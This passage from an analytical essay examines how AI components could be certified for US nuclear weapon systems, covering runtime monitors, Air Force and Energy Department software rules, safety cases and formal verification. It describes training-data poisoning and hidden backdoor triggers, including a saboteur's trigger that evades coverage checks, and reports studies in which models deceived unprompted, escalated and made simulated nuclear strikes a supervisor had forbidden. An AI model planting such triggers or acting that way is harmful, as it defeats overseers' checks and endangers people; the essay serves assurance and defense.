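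Let *S* be the set of states from which the backup can still keep the aircraft safe. The monitor allows a command only if the aircraft will still be in *S* afterward, and otherwise switches to the backup. An aircraft that starts in *S* therefore stays in *S*, whatever the controller commands. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, as well as the sensor data and aircraft model these components use, but not the controller.

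The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a well-tested example. It repeatedly predicts the path an F-16 would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When almost no margin is left, the system takes control, performs the maneuver and gives control back. Its designers ranked avoiding a crash below two other goals, doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, because pilots would have switched off a system that interfered too often. After years of flight tests, the Air Force began fitting the system to operational F-16s in 2014. In 2016 the system pulled a student pilot who had passed out from a steep dive, and it has saved more than ten pilots overall.

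In this example, a human pilot fills the role of the complex controller. A neural network could fill the same role without changing the logic, because the monitor checks only the aircraft's path. The monitor protects only against hazards it can measure, so it would not help against an obstacle missing from the terrain map.

The method works for a flight envelope (the range of speeds, heights and maneuvers within which an aircraft can fly safely) because engineers can describe danger with a few measurable quantities and because a safe action is nearly always available. The maintenance model is similar in both respects. A conventional program could enforce a maximum interval between inspections, ignore any recommendation to exceed it, and use the fixed schedule as the backup.

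Neither condition holds for deciding whether an attack is under way. No instrument measures "attack" in the way an altimeter measures height. A monitor that could detect the classifier's errors would have to identify attacks more accurately than the classifier, in which case officers should use the monitor instead. Also, no output is safe in every case. Switching to "no attack" whenever there was doubt could suppress a real warning, while switching to "attack" could start a war.

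A monitor can still help with narrower questions. It could check whether a planning assistant's draft includes every option on an approved list, but not whether the draft describes those options fairly. For the warning classifier, it could reject tracks with impossible speeds, flag a sensor that has stopped reporting and show officers when data are missing. The 1979 training tape simulated a realistic attack, which could have passed all of these checks.

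## Certifying the software

Monitors and interlocks can contain an AI component only if their own software works correctly. Someone has to establish that it does, and that any learned component designers cannot isolate from a critical signal works correctly too. The Air Force does this through nuclear safety design certification. The Department of the Air Force sets the software rules in DAFMAN 91-119, which also defines critical signals. The manual does not mention machine learning, so a reviewer has to work out how each rule would apply to it.

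### From requirement to certificate

Certification turns a few broad requirements into many specific checks:

1. **Scoping.** The program office describes the new or changed software in an impact statement. The Air Force Safety Center decides which rules apply and how strict the checking must be.
2. **Objectives and requirements.** A certification requirements plan assigns requirements to the software. From these, the verifiers derive nuclear safety objectives, which are high-level goals, and then nuclear safety requirements, the lowest-level statements that they will check.
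3. **Verification plan.** The verifiers link every objective and requirement to a procedure for checking it. At the two stricter levels of checking, the Safety Center has to approve this plan before they carry it out.
4. **Verification.** The verifiers examine the source code and run the program with realistic data, either on hardware equivalent to the real system or on a simulation that they can show to be equivalent.
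5. **Report and certificate.** The verifiers report directly to the Safety Center. If it certifies the software, units may use only that exact configuration.

Suppose that a crew must be able to cancel pre-arming. The objective might be that withdrawing consent always cancels the pre-arming signal. One requirement under that objective might be that a particular function sends a safing command within 50 milliseconds after the consent switch opens. Verifiers can read and test that function, and if it fails, the developers know where to look.

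A program office that cannot meet a rule may seek a deviation. A component that breaks a rule can therefore still be allowed if someone approves the deviation.

### Three levels of checking

The strictest level is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. The next strictest is the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation, and below that is regression testing, which repeats selected tests after a change.

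| | Cross-check analysis | Technical evaluation | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical software | Starts, alters or validates a critical signal, or shares memory with software that can affect one | Carries targeting data, supplies navigation data or tests critical parts | Has changed and does not normally affect critical signals, but might do so unexpectedly |
| What the checkers ask | Does it do what it should, and nothing else that could be unsafe? | Does it do what it should? | Has the change disturbed anything critical? |
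| Who checks | An independent organization | An independent organization | Usually the developer |
| Tests | The verifiers write their own | The verifiers may reuse the developer's | The developer's |
| Tools | The verifiers acquire their own copies | The verifiers acquire their own copies | Shared with the developer |
| Sabotage | The verifiers look for it and protect their own work against it | The verifiers assume that faults are unintentional | The developer assumes that faults are unintentional |

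The verifiers must be managerially, financially and technically independent of the developers. The two groups cannot work for the same company. If both are in government, they may not share a boss below the head of a major command or agency. The development team may not take on a former verifier for three years or the length of the latest release cycle, whichever is longer.

Verifiers also keep their methods secret. They tell the developers what is wrong but not which procedure revealed it, and they report apparent sabotage directly to the Safety Center. AI developers have a similar reason to keep test examples out of a model's training data, because a model can do well on examples it has seen without being any better on new ones. Secrecy is harder to maintain with a learned component, because if developers retrain it after every fault report, they gradually fit it to the hidden tests. The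 verifiers would therefore need new tests for each submission.

How people use a component can change how much checking it needs. The maintenance model needs little checking while it only advises technicians. If crews relied on its predictions instead of testing the parts that make a weapon safe, the model would serve as test equipment. It could then wrongly pass a damaged part, and that possibility is one of the manual's grounds for a technical evaluation. The planning assistant would need a cross-check analysis if its messages went straight to equipment that acted on them. The manual does not cover the warning classifier, which handles no signal to a weapon.

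### A neural network under the rules

In a hypothetical example, a small neural network on a bomber takes twelve readings from the inertial navigation system and the radar and estimates the aircraft's position. The weapon system uses this estimate to help confirm the target's location. The developers have frozen the network's 20,000 parameters, or weights. According to the manual, software that combines navigation sources in this way would most likely need a cross-check analysis.

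The table compares it with the planning assistant, on the assumption that someone has connected the assistant directly to weapon equipment.

| Rule | Navigation network | Planning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source code is intelligible and easily audited | Program passes, weights fail | Weights fail |
| Execution is deterministic | Passes | Fails in its usual form |
| Code cannot modify itself | Passes | Passes on the wording |
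| Fielded version matches the certified one | Passes | Passes only if everything that shapes its output is frozen |
| Lowest-level critical parts have a single purpose | Passes on the wording | Fails |
| Commercial code is open to full review | Does not apply if the Air Force builds it | Fails |
| Sellers of translation tools cannot tell their use | Passes, but the rule omits training data | Passes on the wording, but the rule omits the model itself |
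| Two human affirmations to launch or release, one action to withdraw | Depends on the surrounding system | Depends on the surrounding system |

The manual calls for coding standards that require deterministic execution, and a program must use the same memory layout every time it runs. Software that cancels critical signals or sends safing commands may not use random algorithms. A frozen network suits these rules well. A small one written in C, one of the three recommended languages, performs the same arithmetic in the same order for every input. In this respect, it can be easier to check than a conventional program with thousands of branches.

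The planning assistant would normally generate its text partly at random. Its developers can turn off this randomness, but large models usually run on general-purpose computers, which the manual bars from any component that affects a critical signal. A deterministic network can also still make unpredictable errors. If the navigation network is ten kilometers off for one combination of readings, determinism only ensures that it repeats the error whenever that combination occurs.

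A network that kept learning in service would violate the rule that the fielded software must match the certified configuration, because the manual counts parameters and data files as software. A supplier could argue that the network complied with the ban on self-modifying code, since that ban concerns a program's instructions and learning would change only the weights. If the weights are frozen, a bit-for-bit comparison can confirm that the fielded software matches the certified configuration.

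Freezing the planning assistant's weights is not enough, because its output also depends on its standing instructions and the documents it can search. These would seem to count as configuration and data files, so an officer who added a document to its library would be changing the certified software.

**Human affirmations.** Software must receive two distinct human affirmations that an operator cannot give by accident before it sends the final irreversible signal to launch or release a weapon. Pre-arming followed by release is one acceptable sequence. A single action must be enough to withdraw consent. One person could give both affirmations, so this requirement does not replace the two-person rule. A network can meet the requirement if its output never substitutes for an affirmation and operators can withdraw consent without going through the network.

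The manual states that all source code, even code that another program generated, "should be intelligible and easily audited". The program that runs the navigation network might have 200 lines, which a reviewer could audit in a day. The network's 20,000 weights fail this requirement because nobody can read a rule from them. Counting only the 200 lines as source code would defeat the requirement's purpose, since nearly everything that distinguishes this network from any other is in the weights. It would still not satisfy another rule, which requires the program office to give verifiers enough data to determine compliance "conclusively".

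Developers must also divide software by function and trace each safety requirement to the lowest unit, typically a single function or procedure. A neural network has no such units. Many of the same weights contribute to every answer, so a requirement such as ignoring a jammed radar cannot be traced to any one of them. When verifiers report a fault, developers generally have to retrain the network, which may change answers the verifiers had already accepted.

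The lowest-level components that start or pass on a critical signal must have no other function. The planning assistant cannot meet this rule because its developers built it from a model that can write about almost anything. It would probably also break a related rule that forbids software to repair a damaged pre-arm signal or authorization code, except by mathematically deterministic error correction. Language models tend to fill gaps in damaged text with whatever is most plausible, so the assistant might turn an invalid message into a valid one.

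A designer could instead let the model calculate and have a small conventional program send the signal. The manual suggests a similar arrangement for unreliable processors, in which a small device monitors a regular "keep alive" message and deactivates all critical functions if the message stops. This would catch a crashed network, but not one that was still sending wrong positions on schedule.

Developers may use commercial or open-source software only if the source code is available and they have fully reviewed it. A closed commercial model fails the first condition. Reviewers can obtain the weights of an open-weight model but cannot usefully review them. The manual makes an exception for real-time operating systems, which can qualify partly on their record. They must have been on the market for at least five years and have averaged fewer than two changes a year to the core scheduler. A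 similar exception would rarely help foundation models, which developers tend to replace long before five years have passed.

### Checks that lose their value

A network could pass some of the manual's checks without verifiers examining anything important. Verifiers look for unused code, where a saboteur might hide something, by confirming that their tests run every statement in the program. The navigation network runs almost all its statements for every input, so a single test would give nearly complete coverage. A saboteur could have trained it to report a false position whenever two readings took particular values, and looking for unused code would not reveal this.

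Verifiers finish by recompiling the source code and comparing the result with the delivered file, bit for bit, to confirm that the code they read is the code the developers delivered. For a neural network, the equivalent would be to repeat the training, but this often gives slightly different weights, because parallel processors do not always add numbers in the same order and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

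Developers could train a small network in a fixed order to make the result repeatable, but this is much harder for a large model. Verifiers who only compare two copies of the weights can tell whether someone changed the file after training, but not whether a saboteur corrupted the training data.

The rule on translation tools also has a gap, because it doesn't mention training data or models that someone else has already trained. It requires developers to acquire compilers, which turn source code into machine code, in a way that prevents anyone from inserting malicious code. One method is a "blind buy", in which the seller cannot tell that the tool is for a nuclear weapon. A team could obtain common training software anonymously, but anyone who labels recordings from a bomber's navigation sensors can probably guess what they are for.

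*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8. Conventional code written by an AI is much easier to certify than a neural network, because verifiers can read it. But AI coding assistants are another case the blind-buy rule does not clearly cover, because they turn English into source code rather than source code into machine code. A reviewer should apply the rule anyway, because if an assistant runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier can see the code and may recognize its purpose.

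The manual's rule on flash memory is a more useful precedent. Flash memory wears out, so some devices keep moving data to different locations, which makes verification less dependable. The manual forbids this for data that can directly affect critical software, unless the developers test the relocation program with every possible combination of addresses. A reviewer could likewise require developers to test a neural network with every possible combination of inputs.

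If each of the navigation network's twelve readings has 8 bits, there are 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible inputs. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take about 2.5 million billion years. A network with only two 10-bit readings has about a million possible inputs, which could all be tested in about a second. At that size, developers could replace the network with a table of its outputs and certify the table as conventional software.

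### Digital assurance in the Department of Energy

Air Force certification does not cover most software inside a warhead. The manual exempts software that the Department of Energy produces, maintains and qualifies for its own equipment, as long as the operating and development environments stay identical, down to the compiler and the processor's clock rate. The department's digital assurance rules apply to that software.

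The U.S. Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) defined digital assurance as the practices and controls that make digital technology meet its functional, performance and security requirements while protecting it against subversion. The definition covered technology used to design, produce and test weapons as well as technology inside them. It would therefore have covered an AI tool that helped design a warhead part, even if the part contained no software.

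The order that replaced it in August 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), still requires digital assurance. The department and its contractors must protect against malicious content in the supply chain and assess whether components and codes "have been subverted or corrupted". They must also check whether a control that improves one aspect of surety harms another, and document the tradeoff.

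These orders set goals, whereas the Air Force manual prescribes programming languages and memory settings. The 2024 order described system assurance as "justified confidence" that a system works as intended and has no exploitable vulnerabilities. That description does not rule out neural networks, but developers still have to justify the confidence. Separate directives contain more detailed requirements.

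The Energy Department also gives more weight than the Air Force does to the "always" half of the always/never requirement. In the Air Force manual, software that fails to pass on a pre-arm signal is generally a reliability problem, not a safety problem. The Energy Department's orders protect against "denial of authorized use", which in the 2024 definition included unauthorized acts that make a working weapon seem faulty. An intruder could do this by corrupting the maintenance model's data so that the model ranked sound parts as likely to fail.

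The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) ranks protective measures for work on nuclear explosives at the department's sites. Staff should eliminate a hazard if they can, then use engineered measures, and rely on administrative measures only where engineered ones are impossible or impractical. Two independent measures must interrupt every credible path to an unintended nuclear detonation. By this ranking, leaving the AI out is the best protection and a physical interlock is the next best. Having a person review the AI's output is an administrative measure, so it comes last.

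A component that affects both the warhead and the aircraft or missile would concern both the U.S. Department of Energy and the Department of War. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026) gives the National Nuclear Security Administration a vote in the military-led group that reviews each weapon system's safety. Disagreements the agencies cannot settle go to the departments' joint Nuclear Weapons Council or to its safety committee.

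### When the model changes

Many software teams now use continuous delivery, in which an automated process releases each change as soon as it passes the developers' tests. The Air Force manual forbids this for software that requires a cross-check analysis or a technical evaluation, because it would bypass the independent verifiers. A program office also cannot certify a changed part of nuclear critical software separately, since parts that are safe alone may be unsafe together. The office must therefore return to the certification process after any change to nuclear critical software.

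Other software can change freely if the system keeps it apart from the critical software. An attachment to the manual, added in 2022, sets these main conditions:

- The critical software runs on a separate processor or in a strictly separated area of memory.
- Data flow only outward from the critical software, over a physically one-way link.
- The critical software sends status data automatically and never in response to a request.
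- The other software cannot decrypt critical signals.
- Regression tests run automatically before every release.

Independent verifiers review the design and the release process. If they and the Safety Center are satisfied, the center should allow regular updates without certifying each one. It can still order new checks of the critical software when many small changes have accumulated.

The maintenance model could operate this way, receiving status data from the missile through a one-way link while its developers retrained it every month. The developers would lose this freedom if the model became test equipment that required a technical evaluation. A supplier might then cite the manual's allowance for changes to constants "that only affect the limits of one or more tests". Weights are constants in the programming sense, but retraining changes how the model judges every part, so the allowance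 should not apply.

The navigation network must stay frozen because the critical software is not allowed to process input from continuously delivered software. Suppose the network's supplier issues a new version every three months and certification takes a year. By the time the Air Force fielded a certified version, four newer ones would exist. The program office would never finish if it restarted certification with each release, but if it skipped releases, crews would be using a version whose weaknesses the supplier might already have discovered, and perhaps published.

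The missiles last much longer than AI products. According to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*, the Minuteman III may stay in service until it is 66 or even 80 years old. Even if nobody retrained a network over that period, its processor would probably need replacing. Certified software moved to a different processor must be verified again at the same level, with a focus on the effects of the move. This rule makes sense for neural networks because small rounding differences between processors can change an answer close to a threshold.

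Frequent updates also limit the evidence that testers can collect, because retraining generally resets the count of clean trials. If developers retrained the warning classifier every 90 days, testers relying on observation alone could show only that each version's false alarm rate was below 1 in 30,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes 300 days.

Ordinary equipment can also receive updates. A companion Air Force manual on design treats some non-specialized equipment as already certified as long as it stays in its original condition. The Department of the Air Force requires the Safety Center's approval for modifications that could affect the equipment's software. If a manufacturer sent a new driver-assistance model to a truck that tows weapons, the truck might no longer be in its certified condition. Units that use such equipment should turn off automatic updates.

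When an update fixes a security flaw, slow certification leaves the system vulnerable for longer. But the case for checking every version is stronger for a learned component than for conventional software, because retraining can change any part of its behavior. A program office that wants frequent updates therefore has another reason to keep the AI component outside the critical software.

### The unfinished rewrite

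The Air Force has been revising the manual. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* describes a three-day conference where more than 80 weapons safety experts worked on a new version. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* dates the work to June 2025 and says the service expected to publish the new version later that year. In July 2026 the Air Force's website still carried the 2020 edition with its 2022 changes, and no newer edition appears to be public.

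Segura's account lists emerging technology, cyber requirements and more flexibility for weapons programs among the reasons for the revision, but does not mention machine learning. Col. Andrew Lazar, who led the Weapons Safety Division, told participants that the division would help get systems into service "without slowing you down". Avoiding delays need not weaken the checks, since the manual already lets program offices update isolated software quickly.

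The Department of the Air Force (2026) reissued its parent policy on nuclear surety in January, but the software manual still cites the 2019 edition. The Department of Defense has also tied its surety risk management more closely to cybersecurity. Ferraro reports in *CMMC for AI* that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires. That framework addresses cyber and physical security and is not specific to nuclear weapons, so it would not settle whether anyone can audit a network's weights.

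Short additions to the manual could close several gaps. They could make weights, standing instructions and searchable documents part of the certified configuration, extend the supply-chain rules to training data and pretrained models, and rule out statement coverage as evidence about a neural network. The requirement for intelligible source code is harder to adapt, because the Air Force would have to either keep learned components out of critical software or accept evidence other than a reading of the code.

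## Judging whether a foundation model can be assured

When nobody can read a component line by line, engineers need another way to argue that it is safe. In several industries they use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning connecting the two.

A safety case for the maintenance model might claim that using the model never leaves a faulty safety device in a missile longer than the present inspection schedule would. The argument would be that a conventional program enforces that schedule whatever the model recommends. The evidence would be the verification of that program and records showing that crews carry out the inspections. This case does not depend on the model's accuracy. If the Air Force wanted to inspect parts less often because the model ranked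 them as sound, the argument would have to rely on those rankings, and the evidence would have to include how often the model misses a fault.

A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. To counter this bias, some engineers require a safety case to list and answer "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. One defeater for the maintenance model is that crews may inspect a part carelessly once the model has ranked it as sound.

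### What established standards require

DO-178C, published in 2011, is still the main standard for software on civil aircraft. Developers assign the software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has only 26. At the higher levels, developers refine requirements into a detailed design, trace each requirement to the code and back, and test that the code meets the requirements.

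*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178C. As proof that numerical thresholds are feasible for complex systems, it also cites the requirement that functions such as flight control have a failure probability of at most one in a billion per hour. But that limit applies to the whole aircraft function. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software and relies on a disciplined development process instead, because testing alone could not demonstrate such a low rate.

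A trained network fits neither that process nor the Air Force's tracing rule because, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out, it has no detailed design linking requirements to code.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the substitutes that regulators are working on. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance, in which it asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. This evidence includes documented training data and measurable bounds on how well the model handles new inputs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with individual projects, including a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests efficient cruising altitudes. The network is a level D function because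 the pilot decides whether to follow its suggestions.

The FAA and EASA have both started with models that stay frozen in service, and EASA initially excludes learned components from the two most critical levels, A and B. A joint industry standard for machine learning, ED-324, will at first cover only levels C and D because its drafters could not agree on guidance for the more critical ones. The FAA also objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model. It wants evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

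The European rules are still unfinished:

- **ED-324.** According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the European standards body consulted on a draft in 2025 and aimed to publish in the third quarter of 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG 114*, still lists a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026.
- **EASA's guidance.** The second issue dates from March 2024. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, and took comments until August 12.
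- **EASA's rules.** In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act.

IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) is the basic industrial standard for safety-related electronics. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) reproduces the scale of safety integrity levels (SILs) used in such standards. Each level limits how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule for failure-free trials to the highest failure probability in each range.

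| Level | Permitted chance of failure on demand | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

These trial counts are modest, but a supplier also has to show that a sound process produced the system. For all but the lowest level, the 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults.

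None of these documents sets out a way for a foundation model to be used in a critical function. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion.

### Where the argument loses its support

Suppose a supplier writes a safety case claiming that the planning assistant's drafts give a commander every permitted option and state each constraint correctly. The supplier has to argue from test results to drafts that nobody has seen yet, and that argument is difficult in at least four places.

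EASA expects evidence that a system performs safely within a declared operational domain. Engineers can describe that domain for a network that recommends altitudes by giving ranges for a few measurements, but the planning assistant's domain is anything a commander might write, in any crisis. Broad training does not establish that the assistant is safe throughout that domain. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that developers who keep tuning a model for one setting can make it worse in others, including some that were in its training data.

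A simulation shows how much an overlooked condition can matter. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises, over 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a deadline, while Claude's win rate fell from 100 percent without a deadline to 33 percent with one. A supplier who had not listed deadlines as part of the domain would have missed this change. Open-ended tests alone would have made GPT-5.2 seem passive, yet under a deadline it was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Each model played only a dozen games against its rivals, so the percentages are rough.

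Foundation models are trained on more text than anyone can read, and suppliers often do not disclose where it came from. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) states that a safety engineer cannot trace a language model's recommendation to its source. Developers can make a model cite documents, but a citation does not prove that the model based its answer on that document.

An outsider may also have planted some of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents compromised every size to a similar degree, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean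 data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the training text, which would mean more poisoned documents for a larger model.

If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest training set contained about 260 million of them, and roughly one in a million was poisoned. An inspector would have to read about 3 million at random for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Commercial models are far larger than those in the study, and their developers filter the data and train the models further, so the number of poisoned documents needed may be different for them. However, the same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, so a military that adapts a commercial model with its own documents has to protect those too.

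Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which state the model advised and adding sentences to the text. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the answer options in a new random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

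On the prompts about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. If every prompt had been equally unstable, a model would have given its usual answer on about 84 percent of runs, and at least four of the five answers would have agreed on more than 80 percent of prompts. At least four actually agreed on 67 percent, so the instability was concentrated in some of the prompts or models, and an average would understate how unstable those were.

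The models ran at a setting that allows random variation. Turning it off would make an identical prompt produce the same answer far more often, but wording would still affect the answer. Jensen and colleagues cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording a crisis prompt changed models' decisions, and Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. In Jensen and colleagues' own tests, adding two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and one raising a nuclear strike as a possible response, made three of the eight models choose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often. An officer could easily write such sentences without meaning to steer the result.

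Some failures are harder for a tester to anticipate than a missing option or a false statement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who tested 12 models and saw unprompted deception and simulated nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden. These failures also occurred in models with stronger reasoning. In an earlier study by Rivera and colleagues, all five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a pattern that the researchers could predict. In Payne's games, no model ever conceded or withdrew, and the most any of them did under pressure was reduce the level of violence.

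These simulations do not measure how likely a real planning assistant is to cause a war. The models had only the information in their prompts, played leaders rather than assistants, and may have reproduced the conventions of war games and fiction. Most of the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones. Differences between answers aren't necessarily errors, since Jensen and colleagues accept that different states may have good reason to act differently. In a safety case, the simulations are most useful as defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim. A supplier who claims that an assistant's drafts are balanced should have to show that deadlines, phrasing and the identity of the state do not bias them.

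### The dispute over AI firms' safety claims

Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI firms have borrowed safety engineering terms and changed their meanings.

| Term | In safety engineering | In AI firms' use, according to Khlaaf and West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing a system from harming people, the environment or important assets in a particular use | Making a model follow human intentions, or limiting what it can do in general |
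| Safety case | An argument that a system meets a threshold already set | A basis for setting targets, or a protective measure in itself |
| Red-teaming | A realistic staged attack that tests how well an organization detects and responds | Probing a model for harmful outputs |

A central point of Khlaaf and West's argument is that a risk threshold must be set before a safety case can show that a system meets it. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found risk analysis and who thought that, in a democracy, engineers should estimate risks and public institutions should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by setting a target "based on a safety case", which lets a company choose the standard by which others will judge it. They fear that military officials will see familiar safety terms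 and assume that a product meets the standards those terms usually imply.

Khlaaf and West's second complaint concerns general benchmarks. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, and no test certifies vehicles in general. Military testers likewise check whether a system meets its specification and serves its purpose where people will use it. A model's score on puzzles or exam questions can't establish either for command and control. Khlaaf and West criticize the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which studied military uses of generative AI, for evaluating general capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice.

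The argument about thresholds is persuasive, and nuclear practice supports it. Walske's limits for warheads came from a judgment about how much risk the nation could tolerate, and weapon designers then had to meet them. Other parts of the critique are weaker. Khlaaf and West wrote in 2025 that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, but AI systems have since proved theorems that no person had proved. They also reject human performance as a standard, but a reviewer would still want to know how often staff officers leave out an option, because a planning assistant's errors may replace theirs. The comparison cannot set the threshold, however, because every copy of a model can make the same mistake, while officers' mistakes vary.

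Defenders of AI assurance can point out that Collins and the FAA agreed on evidence for a neural network within existing procedures, so certifying learned software is possible. But that success depended on the model being small, having one task and working alongside a pilot who could ignore it. This is the kind of specific assessment that Khlaaf and West demand, and it offers little support for assuring a general-purpose model in a more critical role.

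*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make in a safety case for one of the most capable models: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Khlaaf and West reply that claims about avoiding "large-scale catastrophe" leave the key terms undefined and give no numbers. In a nuclear system, a reviewer can make the first argument much more precise. If the planning assistant has no connection to any equipment that carries a critical signal, engineers can inspect the wiring to confirm that it cannot send one, although this would not show that its advice is sound.

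The last reply is that models keep getting more reliable, which matters because some thresholds are not very demanding. If an assistant used to drop a constraint from 1 draft in 20 and now does so in 1 in 2,000, its error rate has moved from the SIL 1 range to the SIL 3 range. A supplier could demonstrate this with several thousand realistic drafts. The result would hold only for that version of the model and the kinds of drafts sampled, so it would be much better evidence for routine planning than for the first day of a war.

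### What formal verification can prove

Testing samples a few inputs. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 and two internal units,

*a* = max(0, *x* − 0.5) and *b* = max(0, 0.5 − *x*),

and an output *y* = *a* + *b*. The verifier wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.6. Each unit can reach 0.5, so a quick calculation shows only that *y* is at most 1, which is true but not enough. The verifier then splits the problem. If *x* is at least 0.5, *b* is zero and *y* is at most 0.5. If *x* is below 0.5, *a* is zero and *y* is again at most 0.5. That covers every case and proves the property.

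Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so practical tools compute quick bounds and split only selected units into separate cases. In 2017 Katz and colleagues used such a tool, Reluplex, on experimental collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with five inputs, 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. They proved, for example, that one network always advised a strong right turn when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left.

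The hypothetical navigation network on a bomber is similar in size, with twelve input readings and 20,000 weights. Verifiers could try to prove that its estimate stays within 200 meters of the inertial position whenever the inertial and radar readings are within 100 meters of each other. A proof would cover all 8 × 10²⁸ possible inputs, which no test could. It would also rule out any hidden trigger that a saboteur had planted to break this property, even if nobody knew what the trigger was. The verifiers would still have to show that rounding on the bomber's processor did not invalidate the proof.

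Tools generally prove weaker properties for larger networks. Researchers have verified image classifiers with millions of parameters, and a few with more than 100 million, but they have usually proved only that very small changes to one picture do not alter its label. A similar proof for the warning classifier could show that slight sensor noise would not change its label for one recorded track. It would not show that the label was right, or what the classifier would do with a new type of missile.

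Language models are larger still, and work on their architecture has mostly dealt with small versions and changes to a few words. Another obstacle is that nobody has a mathematical definition of a fair summary of a commander's options, so there would be nothing to prove even with unlimited computing power. Engineers also cannot yet rely on inspecting a model's internal workings. Fujimoto and Benz judge that such methods do not produce evidence that experts would universally accept. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, runtime monitoring and limits on a system's architecture each met only some of the certification objectives.

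### When the model writes the code

A foundation model can contribute to a critical system without being part of it:

1. People write a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do.
2. The model writes a conventional program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A proof checker, a much simpler conventional program, verifies every step of the proof.
4. Only the checked program goes into the system.

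The model's training data, changeable answers and hidden behaviors then matter much less, because the checker rejects a false proof whoever wrote it. European aviation guidance is moving in a compatible direction, as EASA says that a tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The program would still have to meet the usual coding rules, as *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) stresses for avionics.

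Verified software existed long before models could write it, but producing it took a great deal of labor. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. In a later Pentagon research program, seL4 ran on the mission computer of an uncrewed Boeing helicopter. Security testers who were given control of one part of the computer could not break into the rest.

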